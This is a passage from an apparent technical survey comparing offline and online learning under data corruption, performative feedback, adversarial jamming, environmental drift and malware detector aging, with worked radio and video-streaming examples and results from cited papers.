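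The radio example shows where the *d* comes from. Suppose a log has equal numbers of records for the four configurations, and the attacker can rewrite 5% of the log. If it rewrites only records for fast modulation with strong encryption, it can change 20% of them. Setting those scores to zero lowers that configuration's average from 0.79 to 0.632, just below the 0.64 for weak encryption. With more configurations, the same 5% would cover a larger share of the records for any one of them. A longer log does not help, because the number of records the attacker can rewrite grows in proportion.

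A configuration that really fails one time in five could produce the same log, and a learner that discarded the zeros as errors would overrate it. The learner cannot tell false zeros from real failures using the log alone, so however it treats them, it will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also designed learners that come close to this limit. When the log covers only part of the problem, their learner lowers its value estimates for options with little evidence, and it must be given ε to set the size of the reduction. They proved that no learner can adapt to an unknown ε in this case, so the designer has to assume a level of corruption in advance. Robust online learners can avoid this requirement, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the offline problem is strictly harder.

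*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a guarantee based on the total amount of corruption, ζ, instead of the fraction of records. In the linear case, with *n* records, the learner's shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{d\zeta}{n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where *H* is the number of steps in each run of the task. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the other is the error from corruption. If ζ grows no faster than √*n*, corruption does not change the order of the total error. For 10,000 records √*n* is 100, and for a million it is 1,000, so the tolerable corruption per record falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the log, ζ grows in proportion to *n*, and the corruption error stops shrinking as the log gets longer. A nearly matching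 lower bound shows that a better algorithm could not remove it.

For learners that build a model and then search it, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a corruption error of order

$$\frac{CH}{T\,\text{Cov}}$$

where *C* is the level of corruption, *T* is the amount of data and Cov measures how well the log covers the problem. Halving the coverage therefore doubles this error. The accompanying lower bound is smaller only by a factor of *H*, so a designer who wants a much better guarantee needs cleaner data or better coverage.

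### Online and offline attackers compared

The attacks differ in when the attacker has to act, what it has to know, and what it takes to end the harm:

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What it has to know | When the harm ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming an online learner's trials | Whenever the learner tries an unwanted option | Which option is running | After enough clean trials |
| Faking a sensor reading | During each measurement | What the sensor responds to | At the next honest measurement |
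| Editing a log | Once, before training | The log and usually the learning algorithm | After retraining without the false records |
| Altering a reward model | Once, before training | The log and its order, the weights and the bandit algorithm | After replacing the model and rerunning the bandit |

An attacker who edits a log can see all the data before deciding what to change. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the offline problem "relatively easier" for this reason. An online attacker has to estimate the averages during the attack.

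An online attacker sometimes needs to know less about the learner than an offline attacker does. Liu and Shroff's online attack does not require knowledge of the learner's algorithm, but their attacks on logged data do, as do those of Ma and colleagues. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certifying policies against poisoned data, described poisoning offline reinforcement-learning data without knowing the algorithm as an open problem.

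Editing a log can also require a much larger total change than manipulating feedback online, because the log already contains its trials and the attacker has to outweigh them all. If a million records are equally divided between strong and weak encryption, the attacker has to change the scores by about 75,000 points in total to reverse a lead of 0.15. Online, the total grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, and the fully informed attacker in the earlier example needed only 31 points over a million transmissions.

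But poisoning a log can take much less tampering if an efficient online learner recorded it. With the same noise and lead but no attacker, UCB would try weak encryption only about 55 times in a million transmissions. Raising those 55 scores by slightly more than 0.15 each, or about 8 points in total, would make a learner that simply compared averages choose weak encryption. A learner that marks down options with few records would be harder to fool, because the attacker would also have to overcome the markdown.

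## When the environment reacts or the model is wrong

Even with accurate measurements and no attacker, a system can choose badly because the environment changes in response to its choice or because its model makes wrong predictions. An observe-once system assumes that neither happens.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* because they influence the outcomes they predict. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service shows a road as clear and drivers switch to it and fill it.

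Let θ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys that model. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error on each data point *z*, so lower is better, unlike the radio's score. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

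A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The stability test compares models on fixed data, while the optimality test lets the data change with each model. An observe-once system uses neither test and picks the model that does best on data from before deployment. In this notation, the independence assumption is that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every θ, which makes all these choices coincide.

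Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to a video site. Suppose the site predicts that viewers will finish a drama with probability 0.5 + θ and a lecture with probability 0.5 − θ, where the site chooses θ. When θ is zero, viewers finish 70% of dramas and 30% of lectures. The site promotes videos it expects viewers to finish, which changes the completion rates. Each increase of 0.1 in θ raises the rate for dramas by two percentage points and lowers the rate for lectures by two. The loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting a finished video as 1 and an unfinished one as 0.

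| θ | Predicted drama completion | Actual drama completion | Loss on the old data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The model that looks best on the old data, with θ at 0.2, is the worst of the three after deployment. The stable model has θ at 0.25, and its predictions come true. The optimal model has θ at one third. Its predictions are too extreme, but it has the lowest loss after deployment because it promotes dramas so strongly that viewers become easier to predict. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, calls these two ways of achieving a low loss *learning*, which fits current conditions, and *steering*, which changes them.

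### When retraining settles down

The video site could refit its model to the latest data and deploy it again. Starting from zero, θ would go to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approach 0.25. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. The loss function has curvature of at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the condition requires that factor to be below 1.

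If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. With a loss function that has no curvature, for example, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react. Retraining can also fail to settle because the data react abruptly. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. The outcome then always contradicts the prediction, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the importance of abruptness to economists of the 1950s, who showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, some forecast must come true.

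More recent work looks for stability when the reaction is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a site that predicts how long people will watch a video. Say the video's quality is worth two minutes, and every predicted minute adds another 1.5 because the site promotes the video. Ordinary retraining gives predictions of 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which changes the update to

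$$\text{new prediction}=\frac{2+1.5\times\text{old prediction}}{1+\delta}$$

With δ at 1, the predictions approach 4 minutes. That is only half the 8 minutes that people would then watch, so the penalty makes the predictions stable but inaccurate. But a video with half the quality would get a prediction of 2 minutes, so the site would still rank the videos correctly. This depends on the reaction being equally strong for every video. Hardt also shows that if the reaction changes arbitrarily over time, there may be no single stable point.

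*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs no assumption about the reaction, because it lets the system choose at random among several models. It proves that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an equal mix of all the models it has deployed becomes stable on average. In the contradictory example, an equal mix of θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.50 has an average loss of 0.255. The mix produces half ones and half zeros, for which the best single prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so no other model can improve on the mix by more than 0.005. Retraining on only the latest outcome has a loss of 1 in every round.

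Finding a single stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem soon becomes PPAD-hard as the environment reacts more strongly. It is then at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method.

These results assume that the system receives all the data its model produces, but a lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such partial results can undermine the guarantee of convergence. A radio that measures only its current configuration similarly lacks data on the alternatives.

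### Stable but poor

A stable model does not benefit from further retraining, but it is not necessarily good. Perdomo and colleagues' bounds imply that every stable model is close to every optimal one if the loss function is curved and the data react weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal when the data react more strongly.

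Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never provide evidence against them. A designer can check stability by collecting data from the deployed model and looking for a model that fits them better. Checking optimality is harder because those data generally don't show how the world would react to a different model.

A designer who knows the sensitivity ε can rule out some models without deploying them. The data from one deployment can be used to calculate the loss that any other model would have on the same data. The designer can then allow for the shift that deploying the other model might cause, which is at most proportional to ε and to the distance between the two models. However, an attacker need not react gradually. A jammer can ignore one channel and block the next, so a small change in the radio's settings can produce a large change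 in its results.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good outcome either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. If a jammer followed a radio to every channel it used, a prediction that no data would get through would be perfectly accurate.

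### An attacker who waits

An attacker can stay silent while a radio takes its measurement, then jam the configuration the radio chooses. The measurement is accurate, but the conditions change as soon as the radio acts on it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar worst case for learning from samples, in which the sample seems to confirm the predictions and the wider population then contradicts them.

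In game theory, a contest where one side commits first and the other responds is a *Stackelberg game*. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a bank that deploys a credit classifier. Applicants then change whatever they can, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better result. The bank's best strategy is the classifier with the lowest loss after applicants respond, which is the performative optimum.

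A radio can apply the same principle if its designer knows what the attacker can do. In the original running example, fast modulation with strong encryption scores 0.79 on a clean channel, and slow modulation with strong encryption scores 0.59. Suppose a waiting jammer can cut the data rate by 0.6 for fast modulation but only by 0.1 for slow modulation. Jamming then lowers the scores to 0.49 and 0.54, so the radio should commit to slow modulation even though fast modulation scores much higher during the measurement.

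This is still an offline search, except that the model now includes the attacker's response. The quality of its answer depends on how well the designer knows that response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same weakness in work on credit scoring, which usually assumes that every applicant calculates the best response perfectly. If some applicants don't respond at all, the stable points that the standard theory predicts can disappear.

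### Choosing a channel at random

Sometimes every fixed choice is bad. An invented game with two channels shows why. Channel A gives a data rate of 0.8 and channel B gives 0.6, but a jammer can completely block one channel at a time:

| | Jammer blocks A | Jammer blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Radio uses A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Radio uses B | 0.6 | 0 |

An observe-once radio measures both channels while the jammer is silent and commits to A. The jammer then blocks A, and the rate drops to zero. If the radio measures again, it finds A blocked and moves to B, and the jammer follows. As in the contradictory example, the radio will keep switching for as long as it keeps measuring. A jammer that has detected the pattern can block the next channel before the radio moves there.

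Suppose instead that the radio picks a channel at random for each packet, using A with probability *p*. If the jammer blocks A, the radio's average rate is 0.6(1 − *p*), and if it blocks B, the average is 0.8*p*. The jammer will choose whichever is lower, so the radio does best by making the two equal:

$$0.8p=0.6(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{3}{7}$$

The average rate is then about 0.34, whichever channel the jammer blocks. The radio uses the better channel slightly less than half the time, because the jammer has more to gain by blocking it.

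Even if the jammer records thousands of packets and works out the probabilities exactly, it still cannot tell which channel the next packet will use. The sender and receiver therefore have to share a secret random sequence so that they can change channels together. As with other random choices of configuration, the protection disappears if the jammer can recognise the channel and block it before the packet ends.

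The radio can calculate 3/7 from the two clean data rates, fix the probabilities before it transmits, and ignore all feedback afterwards. An attacker who jams particular packets then lowers the data rate but cannot change the probabilities. The radio also has no reason to randomise its encryption, so it can use strong encryption on both channels and vary only the setting that the jammer needs to predict.

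A false observation can still do harm. If the attacker makes channel A look noisy, so that the radio estimates its rate as 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives *p* = 0.75. The radio now uses A more often, even though A looks worse, because the calculation predicts that the jammer will mostly block B. The jammer blocks A instead, and the average rate falls to 0.15. Choosing between the channels with equal probability would make the radio's choice immune to false readings and guarantee an average rate of at least 0.3, about 0.04 less than the guarantee with accurate readings.

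Randomising also lowers the radio's average when there is no jammer, from 0.8 if it always used A to about 0.69 with the 3/7 mix.

Some randomised defences do learn from results. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study a defender that must repeatedly find a good policy from rewards an attacker has altered. The defender draws a setting for its defence at random and adjusts the probabilities after each round. The attacker has an unlimited budget and sees the defender's policy, setting and probabilities after each round. Even so, the defender's regret, compared with always using the best single setting, grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. They also prove that defences which ignore the structure of the attack or the altered rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to the number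 of rounds.

At the end of each round, their defender learns how well its policy performed, and the attacker cannot change that feedback. A radio usually lacks this protection. If it measures its own data rate over the air, an attacker could use jamming to influence how it adjusts its probabilities.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

A designer who models the environment's reaction depends on a second model as well as the first. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, Lin and Zrnic found in 2024 that the extra loss from using such a model has two parts. One shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. The other comes from the model having the wrong form, and more data never removes it. If that error is small and data are scarce, the model can still do better than trial-and-error search.

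When a system picks the option with the highest predicted score, it tends to overestimate that option's true score, even if the model is right on average. Suppose two configurations both have a true score of 0.60, and the model's prediction for each is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. There are four equally likely cases. In three of them, at least one prediction is 0.70, so the system picks a configuration with that predicted score. In the fourth, both predictions are 0.50. The winning prediction therefore averages 0.65, which is 0.05 above the true score. With ten such configurations, the winning prediction is almost always 0.70.

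*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated. If three options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about 2.

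The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because it can win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported only 0.22 because of a simulation error. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07.

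An overestimate does no harm if the radio would have picked the same configuration anyway. The damage occurs when some predictions are less reliable than others, because the search then favours configurations with the least reliable predictions. Suppose the ten configurations with uncertain predictions compete with one that engineers have tested thoroughly and know to score 0.65. At least one of the ten will almost certainly have a predicted score of 0.70, so the radio will choose it and get 0.60.

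Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before comparing them. In the simplest version, the designer pulls each prediction towards the average for its group:

$$\text{adjusted score}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{predicted score}-m)$$

Here *m* is the group's average true score, τ is how much true scores vary around it, and σ is the typical size of the model's errors. If *m* is 0.60, τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, a prediction of 0.70 becomes 0.62, and the radio correctly chooses the tested configuration. But the designer has to know τ and σ, and if the guess at either is poor, the scores can be adjusted too much or too little.

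Live trials are also subject to the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same upward bias on online platforms that use one experiment both to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect. But unlike an observe-once system, which never compares its prediction with the result, a system that keeps measuring the winner collects new results that had no part in selecting it, and these will gradually reveal the overestimate.

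A model error can change the choice of encryption level only if it affects the two levels differently. An error that is the same for both cancels when their scores are compared, as the false noise reading did. Suppose strong encryption halves the data rate but the model omits this. The radio then picks fast modulation with strong encryption, for which the model predicts a score of 0.79, but the actual score is 0.59. Weak encryption would have scored 0.64, so the radio made the wrong choice by its own objective function, although it kept its secrecy and no attacker caused the loss.

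### Searching beyond the data

The same problem is central to *offline model-based optimisation*, which searches for a better design using only a fixed set of past results. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews its use for proteins, materials and the structure of neural networks, where a new test can be very expensive. The usual method trains a neural network to predict each past design's score, then repeatedly adjusts a design to raise the predicted score. This tends to move the design away from the examples the network learned from, into regions where its predictions may be badly wrong. When the search exploits these errors, Kim and colleagues call it *objective hacking*.

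The same problem could occur in a radio. Suppose engineers test frame sizes 1 to 4 in the laboratory and measure data rates of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. A straight line fits these rates perfectly and predicts 0.95 for size 10, the largest the radio allows. But a long frame is more likely to contain an error, and the true rate at size 10 is only 0.30. A search of the model would choose size 10, which would give less than half the data rate of size 4.

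*Conservative* methods reduce the predicted score of candidates that are far from the data. If the engineers subtract 0.06 for every step beyond size 4, the prediction for size 10 falls to 0.59, and the radio chooses size 4. If they subtract only 0.04 per step, the prediction is 0.71 and the radio chooses size 10. The penalty changes the choice only if it exceeds 0.05 per step, the slope of the line, and the four measurements don't show whether a penalty that large is justified. If the true rate had continued to rise, choosing size 4 would have missed a gain of 0.30.

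In 2021, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced a well-known version called conservative objective models, which builds the caution into the network's training. Training searches for designs that the network rates too highly, then lowers its predictions for them relative to those for designs in the data. The designer still has to decide how strong the correction should be, but does not have to define distance from the data directly.

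Kim and colleagues describe offline optimisation as active learning with zero rounds of new tests. An online method tries designs whose performance is uncertain in order to learn from the results. An offline method gets no more results, so there is reason to avoid such designs and prefer ones that score well and resemble the data. It may therefore miss the best design if nobody has tested anything like it.

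These methods are also hard to evaluate, because someone has to find the true scores of the designs they propose. Many benchmarks use mathematical functions, which give exact answers with very little computation. For problems with one objective, researchers typically generate 50,000 example designs from such a function. Kim and colleagues warn that good results on these functions may not carry over to practical problems. The functions are often smooth, whereas changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter how a protein behaves.

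Conservative methods penalise a model's predicted scores for configurations with little data. This protects a search from unreliable predictions about untested configurations, but not from false records of tested ones. If an attacker raises the logged scores of a configuration that appears thousands of times in the data, the penalty will not reduce its predicted score.

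## What a system loses by not learning from results

A system that starts with the best configuration can still fall behind as the environment changes. An online system can detect when its results get worse and try another configuration. An observe-once system keeps its choice until it measures again, and even then the new measurement may not help if its model is out of date.

### When the best option changes

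Suppose a radio can use either of two channels. Over a million transmissions, the score for channel A falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 as neighbours install more equipment on it. The score for channel B rises from 0.3 to 0.9 as other equipment moves away. The scores cross halfway, at 0.6.

A radio that chose A at the start and never reconsidered loses nothing in the first half. In the second half the gap grows from 0 to 0.6, averaging 0.3, so it loses 0.3 × 500,000 = 150,000 points. If the same change took two million transmissions, the loss would be 300,000. The loss from a fixed choice can therefore grow in proportion to the number of transmissions.

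Some definitions of regret do not count this loss. Researchers often compare a learner with the single option that does best over the whole run. Both channels here average 0.6, so a radio that stays on A has no regret by this measure. *Dynamic regret* compares the radio with whichever option is best at each moment, which gives the figure of 150,000. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gap between the two standards can grow in proportion to time.

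### How much of the loss a learner can avoid

Besbes and colleagues limit the drift with a *variation budget*, $V_T$. In each round they take the largest change in any option's average reward, and the sum of these changes over *T* rounds must stay within the budget. The two channels need a budget of 0.6. For any learner choosing among *K* options, some pattern of drift within the budget causes a dynamic regret of at least

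$$C\,(KV_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

where *C* is a constant. They also describe a learner whose regret has the same order, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of *K*.

*K* is in the formula because the learner has to keep checking every option, and $V_T$ because faster drift makes old results useless sooner. If $V_T$ stays fixed, a run eight times as long has only four times the regret, so the average loss per round halves. The radio that stayed on channel A would lose eight times as much. But if $V_T$ grows in proportion to *T*, so does the regret of any learner, and the average loss per round doesn't fall.

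The exponents come from a compromise between remembering and forgetting. Consider a learner that discards its results and starts again every Δ rounds. Learning from noisy results costs about √(*K*Δ) each time, or $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total. Acting on results that have gone stale costs about $\Delta V_T$ in total. Frequent restarts raise the learning cost and rare ones raise the staleness cost. The two are equal when

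$$\Delta=K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3}$$

and each then equals $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With two channels and a million transmissions, the radio should restart about every 18,000 transmissions. Its two costs add up to about 21,000, ignoring constants, against 150,000 for staying on A.

To show that no learner can do much better, Besbes and colleagues imagine an environment that picks an option at random, makes it slightly better than the others for a while, then picks again. The advantage is so small that by the time a learner has enough results to identify the better option, the next pick is about to happen. In their illustration, each pick lasts 16 rounds and the advantage is 0.25.

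### The price of noticing change

Accurate measurements reduce the cost of learning, but even a perfect measurement of an option does not show what the option will be worth an hour later. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates these two problems. In the notation used here, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee is of order

$$\min\left\{T,\;K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQV_TT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\left(V_T,\sqrt{V_T}\right)\right\}$$

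up to a logarithmic factor. *Q* limits the total noise, which Zhang measures by adding up the largest variance in each round. With the radio's usual noise of 0.1, *Q* is 10,000 over a million transmissions. For the two channels, the terms after the comma come to:

| What the learner pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Trying each channel once | 2 |
| Estimating scores that stay constant | 141 |
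| Following drift through the noise | 2,289 |
| Re-checking a channel that may have improved | 849 |

The total is about 3,300, before the constant and the logarithmic factor. Without noise, the two middle costs disappear but the re-checking cost of 849 remains. (If the noise per round stays the same, *Q* grows with *T*, and the third cost has the same order as the bound of Besbes and colleagues.)

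This guarantee assumes the learner knows the limits on noise and drift in advance. Zhang proves that without a known drift limit, no single learner can match the best rate for every amount of drift, even when there is no noise. In the worst case, such a learner falls short of the best rate by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of *T*/*K*.

Zhang also calculates how much a system can lose by never re-checking an alternative. Suppose the current option scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0.4, but the alternative may jump to 0.6 at some unknown moment. Over a million transmissions, a system that never tries the alternative again can lose nearly 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 points. A system that tries it at random once in a thousand transmissions loses about 100 points if nothing changes. If the jump happens, the system takes about 1,000 transmissions to discover it and loses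 about another 100 points in that time. The calculation assumes that there is no noise and that one good result is enough to recognise the improvement.

Occasionally trying the alternatives conflicts with the goal of ordinary bandit algorithms such as UCB, whose regret grows only like log *T* in a stable environment. Zhang proves that any learner with such low regret must, in some cases where an option improves, have regret almost proportional to *T*. Trying the alternatives too seldom therefore makes these learners both the easiest to mislead and slow to notice drift.

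One solution is to force the learner to try options it would otherwise neglect. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that interrupts an ordinary bandit algorithm at regular intervals to run through a set of test options. A detector splits each option's record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. If they differ by more than noise would explain, the algorithm restarts from scratch. In the researchers' own tests, this method outperformed existing ones on nine types of bandit problem. The theoretical guarantee for abrupt changes holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

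A learner with a theoretical guarantee may still fail to notice change in practice. MASTER, a prominent method for changing environments, restarts its learner when the results look too poor for a stable environment. But according to *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), its test never triggers in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds. A radio that made 1,000 choices a second would take four and a half years to complete that many. *DARLING* (2026) also identifies an error in MASTER's regret proof and describes it as apparently unfixable.

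### Two meanings of robustness

Control engineers add feedback to make a system robust, by which they mean that it keeps getting good outcomes when something disturbs it. A security analyst may want to remove feedback, also for robustness, so that the system keeps making good choices when somebody tampers with its inputs.

In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) class offline optimisation as *feedforward* control, because the controller calculates a decision from known data and applies it without checking the result. Suppose a transmitter's signal must arrive with a strength of 10. The controller's model predicts that the received strength will be twice the power setting, so the controller sets the power to 5. If an obstacle missing from the model reduces the strength by 3, the signal arrives at 7, and the controller leaves the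 power at 5 because it does not measure the received signal.

A feedback controller measures the received strength of 7 and raises the power. If each correction is 0.4 times the shortfall, the power goes from 5 to 6.2 and then 6.44, and approaches 6.5. The received strength goes from 7 to 9.4 and then 9.88, and approaches 10. The controller needs no information about the obstacle. Hauswirth and colleagues show more generally that if their feedback controller settles, it fully cancels a constant disturbance of this kind without needing to estimate it.

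If the obstacle is removed and an attacker makes the meter read 3 units too low, the feedback controller raises the power until the meter reads 10, when the true strength is 13. The feedforward controller ignores the meter and correctly keeps the power at 5. Each controller is wrong by 3 units in one of the two situations. At a power of 5, the meter reads 7 in both, so a controller cannot use the readings to determine whether it should respond.

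An offline designer can prepare for a range of disturbances instead of one forecast. Hauswirth and colleagues object that this leads to cautious choices and can take an enormous amount of computation, because the design has to cover every case. Feedback only has to handle the disturbance that occurs.

Feedback has risks even without an attacker. If each correction in the example were 1.2 times the shortfall, the error would grow from 3 to 4.2 and then 5.9. In a simulation by Hauswirth and colleagues, a controller reached one of two solutions or went out of control, depending only on how strongly it reacted.

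A feedback controller still needs part of a model, because it has to know roughly how its settings affect the output. *Towards robustness guarantees for feedback-based optimization* (Colombino, Simpson-Porco and Bernstein, 2019) studies controllers that use a fixed estimate of this effect. Under certain conditions, such a controller settles at a single point, whose maximum distance from the optimum depends on the error in the estimate. The controller does not need a forecast of the disturbance, because it measures the output directly.

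### Routing that ignores traffic

Telephone companies had to choose between these kinds of robustness in the 1960s. Their equipment sent control signals as audible tones on the same line as the conversation, so callers with a "blue box" that copied the tones could make free long-distance calls. The companies responded by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Meier and colleagues compare this with the internet, where routers choose paths by exchanging messages with one another, without using the traffic they carry as input. An attacker therefore needs access to the routers' messages to change a path, and few people have that access.

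But the separation also prevents routers from detecting that traffic is not arriving. Meier and colleagues write that after a failure, routers can keep sending traffic along the failed path for hundreds of seconds. A 300-second failure on a full 10-gigabit-per-second link would lose 375 gigabytes. Routers can also keep using a poor path while a much better one is idle.

Blink shortens the delay after a failure by watching for retransmissions, which an attacker can fake. Meier and colleagues still think networks should use systems of this kind, but want researchers to understand and prevent the attacks.

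### Designs that meet a real network

A fixed design can perform worse than expected, even in an environment that doesn't change, if the designer's model never matched that environment. For example, the program Remy uses simulations to design rules for congestion control, which determines how fast a computer sends data. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning in situ* that Remy's rules have performed well in simulation but inconsistently on real networks.

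PCC instead adjusts its sending rate according to the performance it measures in trials, which an attacker can spoil by dropping packets. Dong, Li and colleagues (2014) report in *PCC* that it often performed ten times better than TCP, the internet's standard protocol, in many difficult environments. This figure does not measure the value of feedback alone, because TCP also reacts to events such as lost packets. Dong and colleagues attribute TCP's poorer performance to its fixed responses, which it applies without checking whether they help. The figure also does not show how PCC would compare with Remy's rules.

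Yan and colleagues compared several designs directly, using video streaming. Their public website, Puffer, showed live television and randomly assigned each session to an algorithm that chose the picture quality of each short piece of video. Viewers did not know which algorithm they had. The main analysis covered 8.5 years of viewing time from about 45,000 internet addresses during 2019:

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
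|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Searches a model with a predictor trained on Puffer's data | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |
| MPC-HM | Searches a model with a simple average of recent speeds | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Uses a more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Pensieve | Uses a neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| BBA | Follows a simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |

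The trial tested how well different designs cope with a real network. It did not test whether a system needs feedback at all, because all five algorithms respond to conditions during a session. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA but had a worse picture, so training in simulation gave it no clear advantage over a simple rule. Yan and colleagues suggest that the recordings used to develop the more sophisticated algorithms may not have included enough of the internet's variability. For example, some earlier designs assumed that a connection's speed jumps between a few steady levels, but Puffer's data did not show this pattern.

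Fugu uses the same kind of search as MPC-HM, but with a better predictor, and it stalled about half as often. Part of the improvement came from other features, such as predicting a range of download times instead of a single one. Fugu chooses by searching a model, like an observe-once radio, but its model comes from the recorded results of real sessions. That keeps the model close to the real network, but lets anyone who can corrupt the records influence it.

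The trial also shows how hard it can be to learn from live results. Yan and colleagues estimated that even with a year of viewing time for each algorithm, they could not reliably detect a 20% difference in stalling. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it depends on measuring how small changes in behaviour affect the outcome. A system that ignores its results loses little if the differences are too small to detect.

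### Malware detectors that age

A malware detector that never updates is safe from anyone who poisons later training data. But malware authors can get past it by changing their software, which is a deliberate form of environmental drift. For example, SoumniBot, an Android trojan, disguises the file in which an app declares its permissions and components.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from up to 11 years later. They scored the detectors out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector built with LightGBM, a standard learning program, scored 97.5 on held-out apps from the training years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

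Nearly all the damage came from missed malware. The detector missed less than 2% of malicious apps from the training years, 51% of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of later ones. Its false alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%, so a company that monitored only false alarms would have thought its detector was improving.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, also tested methods that keep learning. In one of these, published in 2023 by Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner, the detector selects up to 400 new apps each month, receives the correct labels for them, and retrains. The F1 scores below are for detectors that examine an app's code and declared permissions without running it:

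| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, trained on 2013 apps and never updated | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner's method | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| CADE, another method for adapting to drift | 92.4 | 52.2 | 20.6 |

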